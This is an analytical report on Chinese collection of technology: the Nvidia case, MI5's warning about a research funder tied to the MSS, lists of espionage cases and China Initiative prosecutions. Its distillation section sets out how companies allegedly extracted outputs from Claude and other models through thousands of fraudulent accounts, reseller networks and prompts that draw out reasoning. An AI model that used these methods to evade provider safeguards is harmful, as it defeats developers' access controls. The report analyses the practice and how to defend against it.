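A simpler safeguard would not have needed the government. Alice Huang was an executive at a major customer, and a company can require its leaders to tell the board about close personal relationships with people at customers and suppliers. It can then exclude those leaders from decisions about the firms involved. The rule would apply whatever the other person's nationality, and nobody would have to decide whether she was a spy. It would also have worked if the MSS took an interest only later, in which case a background check at the start would have found nothing. But it depends on honesty from people who may have strong private reasons to say nothing.

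Nvidia has since created a board committee to oversee national security and export controls, as well as the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence. It has also deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips. Its chief security officer will now report directly to Jensen Huang. That should give security more weight in most decisions, but it is the wrong arrangement for this risk, because the officer would have to question his own boss about his contacts. The board committee is a better place to raise such questions, if security staff can go to it without Huang's permission.

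Most proposals in Congress since then concern chips. The two House chairmen, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, want an export-control law before the end of the year. Warren also called for tougher laws (Toh, *Singapore Highlighted in US Senate Grilling of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, told Nvidia to preserve its records and asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he fails to appear at a hearing on 17 December.

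Stricter export rules could reduce the diversion of chips whether or not Alice Huang worked for an intelligence service, but the head of an AI company could still be unaware that a foreign service had taken an interest in a friend. Congress could require agencies to consider a defensive briefing whenever intelligence reports name such a person's close contacts, and to record their reasons if they decide against it. Agencies could still withhold a briefing to protect an investigation, but an official would have to make and sign that decision.

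## Organisations as collectors: a research funder and AI companies

Two disputes in 2026 concern collection by organisations, and many of the people who contributed may not have knowingly broken any rule. British officials accuse a Chinese research institute of paying for academic work on behalf of the MSS. American officials accuse Chinese AI companies of training their models on the outputs of American models. The questions about Jensen Huang concerned what passed between two people in one relationship. These disputes raise questions about who paid for a piece of research or who was really behind an account, which a background check on an employee would not reveal.

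### MI5's alert to universities

On 30 September MI5 published an "Espionage Alert" about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). It was the first alert that the service had independently made public, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). MI5 wrote that the institute had "very strong ties" to the MSS and that its main purpose was to fund academic research that "directly improves MSS technical capability for espionage". More than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to its projects, on topics including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object).

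The institute is part of a state-owned conglomerate, according to Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026), but most of China's many state-owned bodies do not work for the MSS. The claim that the institute is tied to the ministry comes from MI5, and the passages that news organisations quoted do not set out the evidence for it. A Guardian article, reposted in China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), reports that MI5 believes it has clear evidence of sensitive information reaching Chinese intelligence, but outsiders cannot check this. China's embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated" and protested to the British government. In its quoted statement, the embassy did not explain who runs the institute or why it pays for research on hidden messages.

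Some coverage went further than MI5 did. Times Higher Education reported that all of the more than 100 academics had contributed "unknowingly". *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) reports that MI5 said only that many had acted in good faith and that some may not have known who was funding the project. The Guardian wrote that the institute had given money to 100 or more academics, but MI5 was counting people who had contributed to projects the institute funded. A British co-author can contribute without receiving any of the money if the grant went to a colleague at a Chinese university. The figure therefore indicates the institute's reach, but not how many people it paid or how many knew what it was.

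Nine days after the alert, Simpson (2026) reported in *Sheffield professor collaborated on work funded by a front for Chinese intelligence* that her newspaper had found three papers funded by the institute. Journals usually name a paper's funders, which is probably how the reporters found these three. If so, anyone could have seen the institute's name before September, but few readers would have had a reason to worry about it.

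The alert gave them one, which matters in law. Section 3 of Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to do something likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service, if the person knows this or reasonably ought to. Section 17 covers taking a material benefit from such a service. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026), an article on a higher-education website, points out that anyone whom the institute supports ought now to know about the MSS. An academic who innocently carried out an experiment in September could have risked prosecution by continuing it in October. Section 951, the American foreign-agent law, is narrower because it would not cover an academic who had never agreed to take direction.

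### How a grant produces capability

Nobody has published a full account of any of the institute's projects, but the way research grants usually work suggests how such a project could help an intelligence service. The funder chooses a problem that the service needs to solve and offers money to a Chinese university. A professor there invites a specialist from abroad, who contributes a method, data or advice. The Chinese team members learn from working with the specialist. The funder can ask for progress reports and code, and it sees the results before they appear in a journal.

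Publication limits the funder's advantage, because every other intelligence service can read the paper too. The funder still chooses the problem, gets a head start, and gains a group of people in China who can take the work further.

The MSS has an obvious use for steganography, since it runs agents abroad who need to send reports secretly. Ji Chaoqun sent his handler background reports disguised as "midterm test questions", and steganography could hide such reports better. But companies also hide marks in pictures to prove ownership, and a researcher may study hidden messages in order to detect them. Research on steganography is therefore a reason to ask about the funder, but choosing the topic is not grounds for suspecting an academic.

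The closest documented American parallel is much looser. Dozens of US universities, including Northwestern University and the University of California, Berkeley, reported receiving a total of $27.6 million in the second half of 2025 from foreign entities on at least one federal watchlist, according to *US universities took millions from Chinese military-linked entities* (2026), a Fox News article. The headline is inaccurate because only some of these entities have ties to the Chinese military. The total also does not separate out AI research or show that any of the money paid for jointly written papers.

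The universities reported this money themselves, so the figures show that disclosure can work when a foreign body pays a university directly. Disclosure probably would not have revealed what MI5 describes. If an American professor had joined a Chinese team that already had a CGTRI grant, the professor's university might have received no money and had nothing to report.

### How distillation works

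Distillation trains a weaker AI model, the student, to answer like a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains the student on them. The developer gets many examples of good work that it would otherwise have to pay experts or use computing power to produce, but it never sees the teacher's weights. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges.

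A Chinese company that wants to train its own model on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation, first needs access to Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so buyers in China go to resellers known as "transfer stations". A reseller controls many accounts, often opened with false details, and passes its customers' requests through them. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

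These resellers charge 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, according to Lawfare. They keep prices low by collecting free sign-up credits in bulk and dividing one subscription among several customers. Some secretly send requests to a cheaper model. They also sell logs of their customers' questions and answers to Chinese model makers for distillation. A student who buys cheap access may therefore be supplying training data to a company he has never dealt with, and a model maker could obtain Claude's answers without opening an account or sending a query.

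A company that does send its own queries tends to concentrate on a few valuable skills, such as writing software. It may send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt. Some prompts ask the model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it has already given and write out that reasoning step by step, because worked reasoning is better training material than a bare answer. Others ask it to grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the student model can learn from the grades. Any one of these requests could come from an ordinary customer. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that begins by telling Claude it is an expert data analyst.

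### The evidence from Anthropic and the US government

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so counting each account's requests would not have exposed the campaigns. Anthropic gave different evidence for each company.

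| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | What tied the traffic to it, in Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, safe answers to politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision | Request data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
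| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request and infrastructure data, and timing that fitted its product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total, while DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1 percent. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations.

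Other US developers made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Lawfare reported that Google had described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini.

The White House made a similar accusation on 23 April in a memo to the heads of federal agencies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He named no company, according to Even Keel News (2026), but a State Department cable soon afterwards named the same three that Anthropic had. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. It also said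 Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI gave the most detailed official account in a joint advisory on 8 September. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and described campaigns since at least late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, Grok and OpenAI's GPT models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that Moonshot had allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development of AI.

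Together these accounts make it very likely that large-scale distillation took place. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, defended export controls on chips in the same post, and described its records without publishing them. But OpenAI complained separately about DeepSeek, and three government agencies have made specific claims about individual models. The agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own records, which would make their advisory less independent than it looks.

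It is much harder to tell how much the Chinese companies gained. The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, and Anthropic wrote that the companies' advances depend on it "in significant part". Counting exchanges cannot confirm this, because an outsider would also need to know how well the same models performed without the American answers, and only the Chinese companies could run that comparison. The agencies have a stronger case when they say that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of acquiring data by distillation. If DeepSeek did train on answers from American models, the figure understates what its model would have cost to build from scratch.

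### What is known about the state's part

None of the published evidence shows that a Chinese official ordered any of this. Kratsios wrote that the culprits were mostly *based in* China, but Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called them "China-backed actors", which implies state support. In September the agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*. CyberScoop summarised this as Beijing tacitly encouraging the practice without directing it. The Next Web sensibly observed that the agencies were far more cautious about the government's role than about the companies' methods, and that readers should not treat their wording as a stronger claim than it is.

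DeepSeek asked Claude for safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid censored topics. Any company that offers a chatbot in China has to satisfy the censors, so the requests show that DeepSeek was preparing a product for the Chinese market. They do not show that the government asked for Claude's answers.

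The companies fit the 2026 US definition of a non-traditional collector fairly well, if a strong Chinese AI industry serves the government's goals. If MI5 is right that CGTRI has very strong ties to the MSS, CGTRI does not fit, because the definition excludes bodies with such ties. In that case, the British academics would be the non-traditional collectors, though unwitting ones.

### Espionage, theft, breach of contract or competition

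The public evidence gives little support for calling distillation espionage. No one has identified an intelligence officer who set the targets. An economic espionage charge would not require one, but it would depend on what the company intended or knew, just as Linwei Ding's case depended on what he intended or knew. The agencies' claim of "awareness" does little to establish this, because it is about what the Chinese government knew.

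Some requests fit the description of theft better than others. An answer that Anthropic sells to any paying customer can hardly be a trade secret. The reasoning a model produces before answering is a stronger candidate, since developers often hide it on purpose. But a prompt that asks Claude to *imagine* the reasoning behind a finished answer may produce a plausible new explanation without disclosing the hidden text. A court would have to decide whether that counts as taking the secret.

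The case for breach of contract is much simpler. Anthropic alleges that the companies violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, and the false account details might also amount to fraud. But finding somebody to sue is difficult. A reseller may have agreed to the terms under an invented name, and the company that trained on the answers may be in Hangzhou, out of reach of an American judgment.

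Distillation is also normal practice in the industry, which is the best argument for treating this as competition. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies accept the technique as legitimate but object to the misuse of accounts, the use of proxies and the evasion of controls. Fortune (2026) asked where industry standard practice begins. American AI companies are also defending lawsuits from authors, artists and news organisations who say the companies trained on their work without permission. Those lawsuits make it awkward for the companies to complain, but they do not excuse opening thousands of accounts under false names.

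The most accurate description is therefore a very large breach of contract carried out by deception. The hidden reasoning may also support a trade secret claim. The US government may act before a court rules. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill under which officials would identify foreign companies that extract features of closed American models and could sanction them.

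### What funding disclosure costs researchers

Staff vetting would not have exposed CGTRI's funding, because a professor with a clean record and no foreign handler could pass every check and still write a paper that the institute paid for. Checking who ultimately funded the research is more useful. MI5 has told universities to review their links with CGTRI and wants academics who work with Chinese universities to make sure that the institute is not behind the funding.

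Wonkhe notes that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations and that tracing the ultimate source of an overseas partner's money is very difficult. A 2023 law provides for a regulator to monitor universities' overseas funding, but that part is not in force and was written to protect free speech. Wonkhe also suspects that MI5 went public because its usual private conversations with university leaders had not worked.

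Disclosure depends on partners being honest and on administrators knowing which names matter. In 2025, a full disclosure might have listed the "China General Technology Research Institute", and an administrator would have had no reason to object. The institute's name is also commonly translated as the China Academy of General Technology, so universities should search for it in Chinese as well. For disclosure to work, governments have to be willing to name the funders they distrust, as MI5 did, and to accept that those funders may then change their names.

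Researchers will bear most of the burden. They have to question partners about money, wait for their universities to check the answers and explain the delay to colleagues who may take offence. Academics who worked with CGTRI in good faith now risk being named in newspaper stories about spying. MI5 advises anyone who continues such research to take their own legal advice, which is expensive for a junior researcher. Some will find it easier to stop working with Chinese colleagues.

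Naming one funder still disrupts much less harmless research than restricting whole universities or countries. China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has added some of China's most prominent universities to a research security blacklist. A proposed US rule would sharply restrict federally funded collaboration with China, and critics in China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) warned of a "near-complete decoupling" of the two countries' scientists. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in the subject, but it is right that a ban on a large university stops thousands of harmless projects along with any harmful ones.

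### What account checks cost customers

Staff vetting also does not prevent distillation, since the people who send the queries do not work for the company whose model they copy. Anthropic has responded with software to detect suspicious patterns in requests and groups of accounts that act together. It has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters used those routes most. Students, independent researchers and new companies are therefore the honest customers most likely to face extra checks, and they often have the fewest documents to prove who they are.

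Monitoring can also flag ordinary work as distillation. A researcher testing a model's safety or a firm analysing a large archive may send thousands of similar prompts, so volume alone is an unreliable sign. Coordination between supposedly separate accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing, is a better one, although a university class doing the same exercise might produce some of it.

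The resellers limit what any of this can achieve. According to Lawfare, the market is sophisticated and profitable enough that US government efforts to disrupt it will have little effect. Anthropic's refusal to sell in China also helps make distillers harder to detect, because honest Chinese developers who want Claude have to use the same resellers. Anthropic could check who these developers are if it sold to them directly, but it would have to give up a restriction it maintains for national security reasons.

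More troublingly, the agencies suggest in the September advisory that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. This could damage a student model, because its developer would not know which answers to discard. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way to find out.

Even an accurate detector could wrongly flag many honest customers. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector wrongly flags one honest account in 500. The provider would then give altered answers to about 20,000 honest customers, nearly as many as there are fraudulent accounts. Some of those customers might be using the answers to write software or check a medical study. Blocking a suspicious account or asking for identification is less effective against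 a distiller, who learns at once that he needs a new account, but it gives an honest customer the chance to complain. The agencies would have companies tell legitimate researchers about altered answers, but a company can tell only those it already recognises as legitimate, and it is unlikely to flag them by mistake.

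## What counts of known cases show

The cases of Ji, Chen and Ding are unusually well documented, but they may not be typical. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in 2021 that the federal government had released no systematic data on espionage. To judge how common each kind of collection is, people have to rely on lists that private researchers compile, mostly from court papers and news reports.

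### Three collections of cases

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists 224 publicly reported incidents of Chinese espionage and covert influence directed at the United States from 2000 to February 2023. The list leaves out the smuggling of controlled goods to China, more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property, and spying on US companies inside China.

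The entries range more widely than that rule suggests. They include the Chinese balloon that the United States shot down in 2023, two people who laundered cryptocurrency for North Korean hackers, and the technical director of an American paint company, who downloaded its secrets before taking a job in Shanghai with Nippon Paint, a Japanese brand. Ji, his handler Xu Yanjun and the chip engineer Peter Kim each appear twice, once when their cases began and again when a court convicted or sentenced them. CSIS calls the list "more anecdotal than we would like".

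Nicholas Eftimiades, a former officer of the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, has built a larger database. It held 274 cases when he described it in The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) and 595 two years later. By February 2025 it held 855, according to Cooper's *Inside The Massive PRC Intelligence Machine Working On US Soil* (2025). Eftimiades includes cases worldwide since 2000 and counts illegal exports, which CSIS leaves out, as espionage. In 2018 these made up 54% of his US cases, compared with 23.5% for economic espionage and 18% for traditional espionage.

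In November 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, published a much smaller collection, *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), which describes about 25 cases of technology leaving US companies for China. Tromblay gives no rule for choosing the cases and calculates no shares, so they show that a method exists but not how common it is. He calls insiders the "most damaging vector" without comparing the damage they do with that from hacking.

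| | CSIS | Eftimiades | ITIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2000 to February 2023 | Since 2000 | 1979 to the 2020s |
| Size | 224 incidents | 855 cases by early 2025 | About 25 cases |
| State bodies | 49% directly involved military or government employees | In the 595-case edition: MSS 16%, military 19%, state-owned companies 20% | No shares |
| Private actors | 41% private Chinese citizens | 23% private companies | No shares |
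| Hackers | 46% | No share found | No share |
| Employees of the victim | No share | No share, but "predominant" method | Most of the cases |
| Students and academics | No share; about ten entries on university researchers | No separate share | No share; several former students |
| AI | About four entries | No share | Google, and Apple's self-driving car project |

### How much the state did

The government employees in CSIS's 49% figure probably include many hackers, since hacking accounts for 46% of incidents and CSIS attributes most of it to state-affiliated groups. The figure therefore does not mean that intelligence officers ran half of the operations in person. Non-Chinese actors, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited, were involved in 10% of incidents.

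Eftimiades's shares come from *How China Spies*, 19FortyFive's review of his 595-case edition. Cooper reported that by 2025 the MSS accounted for half of the cases and the military for almost 30%. New cases alone cannot explain the change. The MSS's earlier share, 16% of 595, is about 95 cases, and half of 855 is about 430, so its total would have risen by more than 330 while the whole database grew by only 260. Either Eftimiades reclassified old cases or the newer shares refer to only some of the cases.

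CSIS's counts have a similar problem. An earlier version of its list, *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), had 152 incidents and put the share of non-Chinese actors at 33%, or about 50 incidents. In the later list of 224 incidents, the share was 10%, or about 22. Both sets of percentages cover only incidents where CSIS could identify the actor, but a change in classification is still the most likely explanation for the drop. The number of people classed as acting for the state therefore depends heavily on the judgment of whoever compiles the list.

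None of the collections reports the share of cases in which a court found a state link proved. Eftimiades attributed illegal arms exports to the Chinese military if it was the known or *believed* end user. In about 60 of his first 274 cases, companies or individuals acted alone for commercial benefit, and he could identify a government body or state-owned company as the final customer in perhaps a fifth of those. That leaves nearly 50 cases, about 18% of the total, with no visible link to the state. Yet *The 5 Faces Of Chinese Espionage* (Eftimiades, 2020) described all 595 cases as efforts that the Communist Party had "sanctioned and abetted".

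These figures support the claim that collection is broad. Two sets of cases, compiled under different rules, both include many state employees and private actors, and Tromblay adds universities, consultancies and the US subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Mattis was right that the professional services matter, but their methods aren't always sophisticated. In 2018 Eftimiades found sophisticated tradecraft in eight MSS cases, simple methods in 22 and no attempt at secrecy in nine.

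### Shared priorities and central direction

The main numerical evidence for central direction is that 435 of Eftimiades's 595 cases, or 73%, targeted technology or information that Chinese policy documents list as a goal. Aerospace accounted for 116 cases and information technology for 113. But those documents cover so much of advanced industry that a thief who ignored them would often steal something they list by chance. A thief might also use them to find out which technologies are subsidized, without taking direction from the state. To show direction, Eftimiades would need to compare his 73% with the equivalent share among thefts that benefited nobody in China.

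Tromblay argues that three cases involving Apple's self-driving car project suggest coordination. One engineer planned to join the carmaker Xiaopeng, and another became an executive at a joint venture between Baidu and Geely. Rival companies hiring from the same small group of specialists could produce this pattern without any coordination.

His account of Walter Liew, who sold DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, is better evidence. At a banquet in 1991, a senior official of the State Council gave Liew "directives" about future contributions to China, and Liew later received a list of key tasks that included this process. Although the state had told him what it wanted, Liew still had to find a buyer himself, and more than a decade afterwards he wrote to a state-owned company offering to sell it the technology.

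Phillips (2025), a former head of the CIA's China operations who reviewed Eftimiades's latest edition, thinks that Chinese collection was once scattershot but now has more focused priorities. Western officials in The Irish Times' *‘On a par with the Russians’* (2022), however, said that several Chinese officers sometimes approached the same target. Both observations fit the loosely organised system that Hannas and Chang describe. The counts are stronger evidence that Beijing sets priorities than that it assigns individual thefts.

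### Missing thefts and extra scrutiny

Eftimiades asks whether his known cases are 90% of the total or 10%, and nobody knows. Some companies never notice a theft, and others keep quiet to avoid explaining one to investors. Google found most of what Ding took only after a tip. 19FortyFive's reviewer adds that people who get caught are the most likely to have used poor methods, so lists of known cases probably overrepresent amateurs and make the Chinese services look less skilled than they are.

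Counts of known cases also leave out lawful transfers. Stoff (2025) argued in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that when China takes from basic research, it often isn't committing espionage or theft under US criminal law. He called official messaging about stolen academic secrets "misleading and misguided".

Other biases inflate the counts. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study of economic espionage cases in the Cardozo Law Review, notes that where police look for crime affects where they find it. The CSIS list seems to illustrate this. About ten of its entries concern university researchers, and all date from January 2020 to January 2022, when the Justice Department was running its China Initiative. Investigators probably began looking harder at universities, since academics had no obvious reason to start and stop so abruptly. In most of these entries, researchers were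 accused of hiding ties to China or making false statements, not of stealing anything.

Case counts can also fall because investigators are moved to other work. By October 2025, the FBI had reassigned about a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement, according to figures that ITIF cites, and some of those agents came from counter-intelligence. A drop in new cases after that would not be good evidence that China is spying less.

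CSIS counts an accusation as one incident, the same as a conviction. Its entry on the researcher Guan Lei lists a charge of destroying evidence and an investigation into whether he transferred software to the Chinese military. Even a count of convictions can quickly become outdated, as Ding's partial acquittal shows.

Headlines can distort the numbers further. The Bradford Era's *House report* (2025) announced "224 espionage incidents in three years", but CSIS counted those incidents over 23 years. The same headline gave 60 "espionage cases" from a House report, a count that also included transnational repression (the harassment of a government's critics abroad).

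### How few cases concern AI

Only about four of CSIS's 224 entries concern AI or self-driving cars. Two involve Apple engineers, one involves a predictive algorithm for farming, and one involves a hacking group whose many targets included machine-learning companies. None involves a developer of large language models. Eftimiades's information technology category does not count AI separately, and Tromblay gives the Google case one sentence.

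AI cases are scarce mostly because of when the lists were compiled. CSIS stopped counting about three months after the release of ChatGPT, when far fewer companies had AI secrets worth stealing. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the intelligence agencies should devote more resources to protecting AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The older lists can't confirm or refute that warning, but they do show how people stole aircraft engines and paint formulas, and an AI company's employees could use many of the same methods.

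### The estimate of $225 billion to $600 billion a year

In 2017 the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private panel, estimated that counterfeit goods, pirated software and stolen trade secrets cost the US economy $225 billion to $600 billion a year. That range is the figure most often given for the cost of Chinese economic espionage, but it includes counterfeiting and piracy, and losses caused by any country. The commission considered China the worst offender.

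With no set of known thefts to add up, the commission assumed that trade secret theft costs between 1% and 3% of national income. That gave $180 billion to $540 billion, which is most of the total at either end. The percentages came from an earlier consultants' study that had used other illicit activities, such as corruption and drug trafficking, as a guide. The range is therefore wide because the assumed percentage is uncertain.

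Later accounts often drop these details. The Irish Times reported an estimate that Chinese commercial espionage alone accounted for as much as $600 billion of stolen intellectual property a year. A Washington Examiner headline, *New warning about Chinese student ‘espionage,’ which costs US $600 billion*, attributed the figure to student espionage, though the original estimate doesn't single out students. Eftimiades quotes $360 billion for China's share without explaining the calculation, and Phillips writes of trillions lost worldwide. CSIS is more careful, writing that nobody can measure the long-term cost precisely and that estimates for commercial and technological espionage run into the billions.

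None of this can be converted into a figure for losses in AI research. A loss defined as a percentage of national income rises whenever the economy grows, even if nobody steals anything. Google still had its chip designs after Ding copied them, so its loss depended on whether someone built a competing system with them, and how soon. The restitution the judge ordered is not a good guide to the designs' value either. An AI company may lose customers to distillation even if nobody steals a trade secret. If stolen model weights helped a foreign army, lost sales would not measure the harm.

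### Dividing by the number of students

Almost 266,000 Chinese students were enrolled in the United States in 2024/25, down 4.1% from the year before, according to Higher Ed Dive. They made up a little over a fifth of the 1,177,766 international students counted in IIE's *United States Hosts 1.2 Million International Students at Colleges and Universities* (2025). No set of known cases records how many of the people collecting intelligence were students, so dividing cases by the number of students can only set rough limits. The first three rows below make the absurd assumption that students were responsible for every case.

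| Cases counted | Cases a year | Rate among 266,000 students |
|---|---|---|
| All 855 of Eftimiades's cases worldwide, over 25 years | 34 | 1 in 7,800 a year |
| All 224 CSIS incidents, over 23 years | 9.7 | 1 in 27,000 a year |
| CSIS incidents without hacking, about 121 | 5.3 | 1 in 51,000 a year |
| CSIS entries on university researchers, about ten | 0.4 | 1 in 610,000 a year |

The number of students has changed a lot since 2000, so only the rates' orders of magnitude matter. If the known cases are a tenth of the real total, every rate is ten times higher, and the rate based on the CSIS total becomes 1 in 2,700. The true population is also larger than 266,000, because it includes visiting scholars and graduates who stay to work. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) found that 83% of Chinese doctoral graduates of US universities stay in the United States for at least five years.

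Nowrasteh (2021), *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, covers a more suitable population and has similar results. It identified 1,485 people who spied on US soil for any country or company between 1990 and 2019, excluding hackers abroad. Of these, 184 were born in China, which Nowrasteh puts at about 1 in 404,000 Chinese-born people a year. That is about 32 times the rate for native-born Americans, 1 in 13.1 million. Even if heavier scrutiny explains part of the difference, it is large enough to matter when a counter-intelligence service decides where to look. It is nearly useless for judging one student, since almost everyone in the higher-risk group is innocent. Nowrasteh also counts 276 people who spied for China, so at least 92 of them, a third, were born somewhere else.

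Some collectors did study in the United States. Wei Pang and Hao Zhang earned doctorates at the University of Southern California in 2006 and went to work for two American makers of wireless components. According to Tromblay, they took trade secrets from those employers for a joint venture with Tianjin University, and a US court convicted Zhang of economic espionage in 2020. But the plan Tromblay describes began after they had started work, and they had access to the secrets as employees. The counts contain little evidence that current students do much of the stealing. Some students may still pass on unprotected research, but that would seldom appear in a list of crimes.

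## The China Initiative and the cost of prosecution

From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, its first formal effort to find and prosecute people who steal American technology for China. Very few Chinese-born researchers in the United States do this, so the programme's success depended on how well investigators could identify those who did, and on what happened to the people they identified wrongly.

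### From trade secrets to grant applications

The Department of Justice's fact sheet for the launch listed ten goals, beginning with trade secret theft. The second was a strategy for dealing with "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers who were "being coopted into transferring technology contrary to U.S. interests". Other goals concerned foreign investment, telecommunications equipment and unregistered lobbying for China.

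The second goal described a kind of person without naming a crime. A professor who discusses unclassified results with colleagues in China is usually free to do so, and universities keep few of the secrets that the Economic Espionage Act protects. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) found that prosecutors alleged theft from an academic or government research institution in only 3% of the cases they brought under that law between 1996 and 2020. Kim, a lawyer, did the research with the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans.

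Prosecutors who wanted to charge academics therefore examined the academics' grant paperwork. Scientists who apply for federal grants have to declare certain other funding and posts. A knowingly false declaration can be a crime, and using one to obtain a grant can be wire fraud, even if the undisclosed tie was legal. In December 2019 a research institute in Michigan paid $5.5 million to settle allegations that it had hidden Chinese grants to two of its scientists. A month later the FBI arrested Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, and arrests of other academics followed. In June 2021 the Justice Department's website listed 71 prosecutions under the programme. APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, from a group that campaigns for Asian American scientists, counted 24 scientists in 23 of the programme's cases.

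The Department of Justice never defined what made a case part of the initiative, and its list of cases changed over time. The November 2021 version (Department of Justice, 2021) has no entry for Anming Hu, whom a judge had acquitted two months earlier. His case was one of the programme's best-known failures, so the list gives an incomplete picture of the programme's results.

### Hu, Chen and Zheng

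Hu was an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee. Prosecutors accused him of hiding a post at a Beijing university while he took research money from NASA, which is not allowed to fund joint work with Chinese institutions. In June 2021 the jury could not agree on a verdict. In September the judge acquitted Hu on every count because the government had not shown that he meant to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. Gorski and Toomey (2021), two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that the government had turned an employment or administrative matter into a crime.

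Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a professor of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, at his home in January 2021. According to WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*, prosecutors alleged that he had left out seven affiliations with Chinese universities and government bodies when he applied for $2.7 million from the Energy Department. According to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*, they dropped the case a year later, before trial, conceding that they could no longer meet their burden of proof. In an interview with Tong (2025), in *It won’t take long until it’s my turn*, Chen said the arrest was a shock to his wife and daughter, who were there.

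The prosecution of Song-Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, ended in a conviction. Zheng received $4.1 million in grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, but did not tell the NIH that he belonged to the Thousand Talents Plan. He pleaded guilty in November 2020 to making false statements, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison and ordered him to repay more than $3.4 million to the NIH and about $413,000 to the university. *Scientists as spies* (Vogel, 2023) reports that the government also alleged he had used his talent-plan post to pass knowledge from his NIH research to a university in Guangzhou. His conviction was for false statements, so it did not establish that he had stolen anything.

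Prosecutors in these cases had to prove intent and show that the omission mattered to the agency, and both are hard to do when the forms are vague. Ellis (2022), a strong supporter of the programme, conceded in *DOJ Emboldens China by Ending Initiative* that before January 2021 federal agencies did not have to record much of the information that prosecutors needed. Ellis wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and later became deputy director of the CIA.

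### Who was charged, and how the cases ended

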